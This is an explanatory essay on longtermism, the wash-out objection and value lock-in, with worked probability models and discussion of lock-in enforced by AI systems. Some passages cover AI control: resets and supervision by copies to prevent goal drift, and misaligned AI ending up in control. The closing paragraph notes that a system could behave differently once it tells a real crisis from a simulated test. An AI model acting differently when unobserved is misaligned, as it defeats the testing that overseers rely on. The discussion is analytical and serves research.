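In Allen and Donaldson's simulations, the effect of a shock on an American town faded by about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, about 0.004 per cent of it would remain after a thousand years. Some philosophers who defend *longtermism*, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, nevertheless think that people alive today could affect how civilisation goes for millions of years. Their case for longtermism depends on whether any effect of a present action can last that long.

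### The wash-out objection

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call the main doubt the washing-out hypothesis. It holds that the expected difference in value between our options shrinks so fast as we look further ahead that near-term effects matter most. The actual effects of a choice may still last. For example, a delayed bus may change which couples meet, and therefore who is born for the rest of history. But nobody can tell whether those people will be better or worse off, so the expected difference in value is about zero.

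The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that nothing we can do now has a non-negligible expected benefit a billion years ahead. One of his reasons is that we cannot tell which actions would be good or bad that far ahead. He illustrates this with an invented case for nuclear war. Suppose humanity has a 2 per cent chance of destroying itself each century. A war now has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, but it would frighten the survivors into reducing the later risk to 1.9 per cent per century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years then rises from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. Schwitzgebel does not want a war, but he thinks the usual arguments for reducing extinction risk rest on guesses that are just as loose. He also points out that small risks compound, so that at 2 per cent a century, the chance of lasting a billion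 years has more than 87,000 zeros after the decimal point.

Forecasts can also become useless gradually. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist who receives signals about the future value of an action that get noisier the further ahead they reach. Suppose the signals indicate a gain of one unit in every future year, the altruist's prior estimate is zero with a variance of 1, and the noise for year t has a variance of t². With normally distributed errors, Bayes' rule reduces the estimate for year t to 1/(1 + t²), or 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10 for the first three years. Over an endless future, these estimates sum to less than 1.1 units. If the variance of the noise grows only in proportion to t, the estimates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Whether the far future dominates the calculation therefore depends on how fast our forecasts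 get worse.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects wash out in some decisions, but describe a situation in which they would not. Suppose the world could settle into either of two extremely persistent conditions, one better than the other, and we can change the probability of reaching the better one. For example, each condition might last a million years before giving way to the same third condition, and one might be better by one unit of value a year. An action that raises the chance of the better one by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 1,000 units. This is selection among several equilibria, as in the models of competing technologies, except that each equilibrium only has to last a very long time, not forever.

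Their clearest example is human extinction, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. But both conditions have to persist. MacAskill has since argued that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If none did, he argues, aliens would have about an even chance of settling our part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, human extinction would leave our part of the cosmos empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives there, rather than whether anyone does.

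### Two definitions for the very long run

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme persistence technically feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They consider a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability.

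These are the probabilities of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Tosses of a biased coin lock in nothing for this observer, who already knew the bias, but draws from a Pólya urn do reduce the observer's uncertainty.

Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in requires that another outcome was once possible, whereas the definition of an absorbing state does not. In the market of identical adopters, technology A wins every rerun, so the result was never uncertain and the market never locks in by their definition. They deliberately avoid Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), under which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change, because it forces the analyst to say who could make the change. That is difficult if a society consists of beings designed to dislike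 the change. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from a thoughtful society that is open to change but unlikely to want it.

MacAskill prefers a broader concept, *persistent path dependence*. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he sets three conditions for effects that can answer the wash-out objection:

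- The effects could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, assuming that this is long.
- They change the value that we should expect the future to have, even in the very distant future.

A port on a coast's only natural harbour fails the first condition, and a summer fashion fails the second. The delayed bus meets the first two but fails the third.

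MacAskill thinks that defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave is too narrow, because it excludes some of the most important cases. For example, a ruling group might shape society as it likes indefinitely. Its members could change their minds at any time, so the state is not inescapable, but they never do. People outside the group would see no difference between a regime that cannot change and one with a one-in-a-million chance each year of choosing to.

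Defining lock-in as a state that probably persists causes other problems. Society might be committed to a narrow range of paths along which it keeps changing, such as an endless cycle of booms and busts. Or an event might determine the final outcome long before it arrives. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the invention of superintelligent AI. In either case the government might later change a great deal, but the event could still affect how good the distant future is. He thinks Finnveden and colleagues have the best definition of lock-in, but since nothing determines how much uncertainty must disappear, he regards lock-in as simply a large amount of predictable path dependence.

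### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Let V be the value of the future and H everything that happens this century. The variance of V then has two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | H]) + E[Var(V | H)]

The first part is the variation that this century's events settle, and the second is the variation that remains, on average, afterwards. By MacAskill's estimate, the first part is about a third of the total. We used the same measure earlier for a whole system, and the first draw in a Pólya urn settles the same share.

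Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If this century settles a third of the variance, its events will typically move the chance of the good outcome from 50 per cent to about 79 or 21 per cent. If the variance were instead settled evenly over a million years, each century would settle only 0.01 per cent. MacAskill attributes most of this century's reduction in variance to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, so those causes alone would settle more than a sixth of the variance.

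The estimate is a personal judgement, and we cannot rerun the century to check it. It also depends on how we measure value. Suppose the future has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 10,000 and is otherwise worth between 0 and 100. Nearly all of the variance then comes from whether the future is worth 10,000, so a century that settled everything else would hardly reduce the variance.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

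The variance measure applies to a whole century. For a single event, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value it adds into three factors. Suppose that if the event happens, some feature of the world, such as a law, contributes a total value V and lasts for a time T. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to V and T. Then

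Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

The product of the three is ΔV. In the paper's example, the feature is worth more in each successive period:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature if present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present with the event? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the event, the feature lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. The event accounts for two of them, so contingency is 1/2. Those two periods add 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the value the event adds.

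Significance here is the value per added period, which differs from the average value per period (15/4 with the event and 3 without it). MacAskill and colleagues also give an alternative version, in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. In the example, these are 15/4 and 9/15, and multiplying them by T = 4 again gives 9.

In this framework, the contingency of a decision is the share of a feature's lifespan during which the feature would not have existed without that decision. It does not depend on chance or surprise. A deliberate and fully explained decision has a contingency of 1 if the feature would never have existed without it. If a reform lasts 1,000 years but would have happened ten years later anyway, the decision has a contingency of 0.01, however unexpected it was.

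When the outcome is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues replace V and T with their expected values, and warn against multiplying average persistence by average contingency. Suppose there is an even chance that a law would last 100 years and pass only with our support, or last 1,900 years and pass anyway. Our support adds 50 years on average. But average persistence is 1,000 years and average contingency is 1/2, so multiplying them would wrongly give 500 years. People who argue from famous long-lived institutions could easily make this mistake, since the features that last longest may be those that many different histories would have produced.

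### When lock-in can be permanent

A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Any constant chance of falling, however small, rules out permanent lock-in, so a regime can last for ever only if its chance of falling shrinks over time.

Let pₖ be the chance that the regime falls in year k if it has lasted until then, and suppose that this is never 1. The chance that it lasts n years is

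(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Whether this product stays above zero depends on the sum of the chances:

1. Each factor 1 − pₖ is at most e to the power −pₖ, so the whole product is at most e to the power −(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). If the sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero.
2. If the sum is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining chances add up to less than 1/2. The chance of falling in any of those years is no greater than their sum, so a regime that gets that far will last for ever with a probability of more than 1/2.
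3. The chance of getting that far is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is also positive.

Permanent survival is therefore possible if and only if the yearly chances of escape have a finite sum.

| Chance of falling in year k | Sum of the chances | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Infinite | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1/(k + 1) | Infinite | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0 |
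| 1/(k + 1)² | 0.64 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the regime's risk of falling shrinks every year and approaches zero, but the regime still falls eventually. To have a chance of lasting forever, a regime needs its risk to shrink fast enough. Because its risk changes over time, such a regime is one of Page's changing processes, to which the Ergodic Theorem does not apply.

For most purposes, a state that lasts a very long time can be treated as permanent. If its yearly risk of ending is about 0.7 in a million, it has an even chance of lasting a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) asks how small the yearly risk of events that cancel the effect of our actions must be for the far future to dominate a decision. If we want to prevent extinction, for example, these events include a later catastrophe that ends civilisation anyway, and the rise of a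 new civilisation that would have replaced an extinct one. If they occur at a constant rate r per year, our action still makes a difference after t years with probability e⁻ʳᵗ.

If the benefit of survival is the same every year, the total expected benefit is proportional to 1/r, so making the risk r ten times smaller makes the action ten times as valuable. If civilisation instead spreads through space at a constant speed, the number of stars it has reached grows roughly as t³, and the total expected benefit is proportional to 1/r⁴. Making r ten times smaller then makes the action about 10,000 times as valuable, at least over part of the range.

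Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research to reduce the risk of human extinction. The result depends on r, the yearly chance of an event that would cancel the research's long-run effect. Under cautious assumptions, the research is better only if r is below about 1 in 7,400 if humanity settles space, or 1 in 83 million if it doesn't. Less cautious assumptions about the chance of success and the size of the future population raise the threshold without space settlement to about 0.6 per cent. He calls r the most consequential number in the model and the hardest to estimate.

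Uncertainty about r favours the long term, but the result can depend almost entirely on an unlikely value of r. If you are 99 per cent sure that r is 1 in 100 and give a 1 per cent chance to 1 in 100 million, the average of 1/r in the model without space settlement is about a million years, and 99.99 per cent of it comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney notes that this exposes the argument to the charge of fanaticism, meaning that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine its conclusion.

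### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill argues that a regime could last forever without having the means to do so when it begins. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for ten years. In that time they make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure a further 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Finnveden and colleagues had already observed that an institution could increase its stability gradually, without committing all the resources at the start, waiting for all the technology or deciding immediately what to preserve.

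Whether such a regime lasts for ever depends on how its chance of failure changes between stages. If it has a 10 per cent chance of failing at every stage, it will certainly fall eventually, because its chance of surviving n stages is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. But if the chance of failure halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, the chances add up to only 20 per cent, and the regime lasts for ever with a probability of about 81 per cent.

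In the second case, the yearly risk has to fall about fourfold at each stage, because the risk per stage halves while the length of the stage doubles. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, a 5 per cent risk over 20 years is about 0.26 per cent a year, and a 2.5 per cent risk over 40 years is about 0.06 per cent a year. If the yearly risk only halves, the risk per stage stays about the same and the regime eventually falls. MacAskill describes each stage in his example as very likely to succeed, which fits both cases.

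The regime that is certain to fall can still last a very long time. It has a 17 per cent chance of completing 17 stages, which would take it past 1.3 million years, and a 6 per cent chance of completing 27, which would take it past 1.3 billion. Its expected duration is infinite, because each stage is twice as long as the one before and only 10 per cent less likely to be completed. Such a regime could meet MacAskill's condition about expected duration without being permanently locked in.

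In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests using the same process for good ends. A one-month pause in the development of advanced AI could give decision-makers time to see that they need another month, and eventually much longer. Jacob Watts, a commenter on the post, objected that rulers who want power now will probably still want it later, but people who are reflecting may change their motives, so it is less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one. Watts also noted that a series of ever-longer constitutional agreements could itself be a gradual lock-in.

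### What could lower the chance of escape

Past regimes fell for reasons that Finnveden and colleagues think technology could largely remove. Their main proposal is an institution that AI systems run and enforce. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution in this way:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives that system control of the government, or ensures that all military and police AI obeys the constitution.
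3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts the original copy to check whether the working systems still follow the original goals.

Storing data is the easy part of lock-in. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of corruption before the next check, and the institution treats the majority version as correct. With three independent copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and with five, about 0.001 per cent. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold, so an institution that keeps adding copies can keep the sum of this risk over all future checks finite.

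The goals of the AI systems are harder to preserve. Error correction can keep stored data intact, but it cannot prevent changes that result from processing the data correctly, and a system that governs has to keep learning. To limit such changes, Finnveden and colleagues propose frequent resets, supervision by less experienced copies and votes among copies with different experiences. A very cautious institution could also forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but concede that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of it. Their argument also assumes that someone works out how to give AI systems the intended goals. If nobody does, they think AI systems with other goals will probably end up in control.

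| Past source of change | What might remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and succession | Longer lives, or rulers who are digital copies | Rulers can change their minds |
| New generations with new values | Design of successors' preferences | Unforeseen effects of the design |
| Disloyal soldiers and officials | AI systems in their place | Drift in the systems' goals |
| New technology | A point at which society has discovered nearly everything | A long wait before that point |
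| Attack from outside | World government, or territory that is easy to defend | Rival powers and alien civilisations |

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that stable institutions are feasible, not that anybody will build them. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which would be compatible with complete stagnation. They think alien civilisations are the most likely cause of failure over billions of years. MacAskill is also not confident that the relevant events will occur, but he thinks that rulers who can extend their power will probably try. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that a regime could continually replace its AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model.

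Beliefs might also become entrenched without a ruler intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from each other. The critical point is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much humans and AI trust each other. When both trust levels are 0.1, the group reaches this point at 101 agents. The group's belief converged towards the truth in 15 simulations just below the critical point, but settled on a falsehood in all 15 just above it. The paper treats a loss of diversity as an observable sign of lock-in, but diversity also falls when people converge on the truth, so it cannot distinguish the two cases on its own.

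A later model, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), adds institutions to the loop. Institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions, which may make entrenched values harder to escape than when only individuals and AI interact. The two models show how such feedback could work, but they don't measure its strength in real societies.

### Hanson's doubts and Karnofsky's weak point

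In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book on the subject, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality would not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change greatly. Software never dies, but its behaviour changes and it "consistently rots". Immortality would not necessarily lead to rule by a single power either, since immortals could compete with each other. Hanson says MacAskill's argument therefore depends on one power taking over the world and keeping its values. According to Hanson, the only scenario MacAskill offers that could achieve this is a sudden jump in one AI system's abilities, which Hanson doubts. Even if this happened, he would expect competition from aliens within about a billion years.

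Hanson's comparison with firms is a fair warning about complex organisations, but a firm cannot restart its founders and ask them what they meant. Finnveden and colleagues base their case on the ability to do this, so the disagreement is about whether resets and supervision would stop drift. Their argument does not need a sudden jump, only roughly human-level AI and an agreement among a large majority of the world's powers to set up a common institution. MacAskill's later essay adds treaties enforced by AI and star systems that are much easier to defend than to attack. The two sides mostly agree about aliens. Finnveden and colleagues also expect first contact to be billions of years away, and they count anything that lasts millions of years and substantially affects the value of the future as lock-in.

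Hanson also distinguishes takeover from a slower process in which competition makes the fittest values the most common. If the same values would win in every rerun, this process would bring stability without path dependence, as with the port. He guesses that central powers strong enough to regulate competition would make values converge much faster. In his view, MacAskill's proposal to limit competition while humanity reflects could therefore cause the kind of lock-in it is supposed to prevent.

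Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that this could be the most important century in human history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that argument and calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks that technology could remove ageing, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as sources of instability, and that governments might have less left to improve. Competition between societies could remain a source of instability, because advanced societies could still attack one another.

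Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end. The first society to develop advanced AI might gain an overwhelming lead, the major powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements in space might be easy to defend. If competition does not end, the result may still be predictable, since constant military competition would favour the most ambitious and aggressive beings. He distinguishes three futures: deliberate lock-in, predictable competition, and a world that stays truly open. He argues that if this century determines which of them we get, it has great influence even if we get the open one. He also thinks that most of his wider argument would hold without lock-in, because the transition to a world that humans no longer run would still matter.

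Even if values can become locked in, they may not be good ones. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could become locked in, but think that as long as people remain partial to themselves and those close to them, concern for the distant future is unlikely to be among the values that last. This challenges MacAskill's third condition more than the other two.

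### What past data can inform

Historical records put only a loose upper limit on the yearly chance of escape from lock-in. If an institution has lasted N years, a yearly risk of failure above about 3/N is implausible, because an institution with that risk would last so long at most about one time in twenty. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values in the US Constitution, which have lasted over 250 years, might persist for an extremely long time if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then build on those values. Their record alone is compatible with a yearly risk of 1.2 per cent, at which the chance of lasting another thousand years is less than 1 in 100,000. To show that a type of institution has a yearly risk below one in a million, we would need about three million years of observation, added up over many institutions, without a failure.

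Data can also show whether older institutions are safer, which matters for the finite-sum condition. But lasting differences between institutions can make older ones safer on average even if none becomes safer with age. Suppose half of all institutions always have a 5 per cent chance of failing each year and the other half always have a 0.5 per cent chance. The average risk among the survivors falls from 2.75 per cent to about 0.9 per cent after 50 years, because most of the fragile ones have failed. Someone who read this as growing entrenchment and projected it into the future would greatly overestimate how long any one institution will last.

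There is better evidence about natural extinction. Homo sapiens has existed for over 200,000 years, and Greaves and MacAskill cite a study that infers from this that we can expect at least 87,000 more before natural causes end the species. If natural causes gave the species an average lifetime of 87,000 years, it would have had only a 10 per cent chance of lasting this long. The estimate does not cover risks that humans create.

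Evidence about particular causes of change is more directly useful. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that immortality alone would do little to prolong dictatorships. Similar reasoning applies to other causes of change. Suppose a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and technology removes the causes of three-quarters of this risk. The remaining risk of 0.5 per cent a year would still leave the regime with less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. A case for lock-in therefore has to address nearly all the causes of a regime's collapse.

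Historical examples of lasting influence are harder to use. According to *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad finds few established cases of persistent long-term effects. Some of these cases have other explanations, and most tend to involve events that also had large short-term effects. Conley and Kelly's results on persistence studies give further reason for caution. MacAskill replies that past instability does not imply future instability, just as a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. This answers the claim that lock-in is impossible, but the analogy holds only if something makes history less unstable, and the past record cannot show that anything will.

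AI systems could eventually provide better evidence about at least one of the missing quantities, because researchers can copy them and run the same history many times. Finnveden and colleagues propose placing copies of a system in many simulated situations and checking whether its goals change. If a million independent runs showed no drift, a risk above about three in a million per run would be implausible. But that bound would apply only to the situations tested, and a system that could tell a real crisis from a simulated one might behave differently in the real one.
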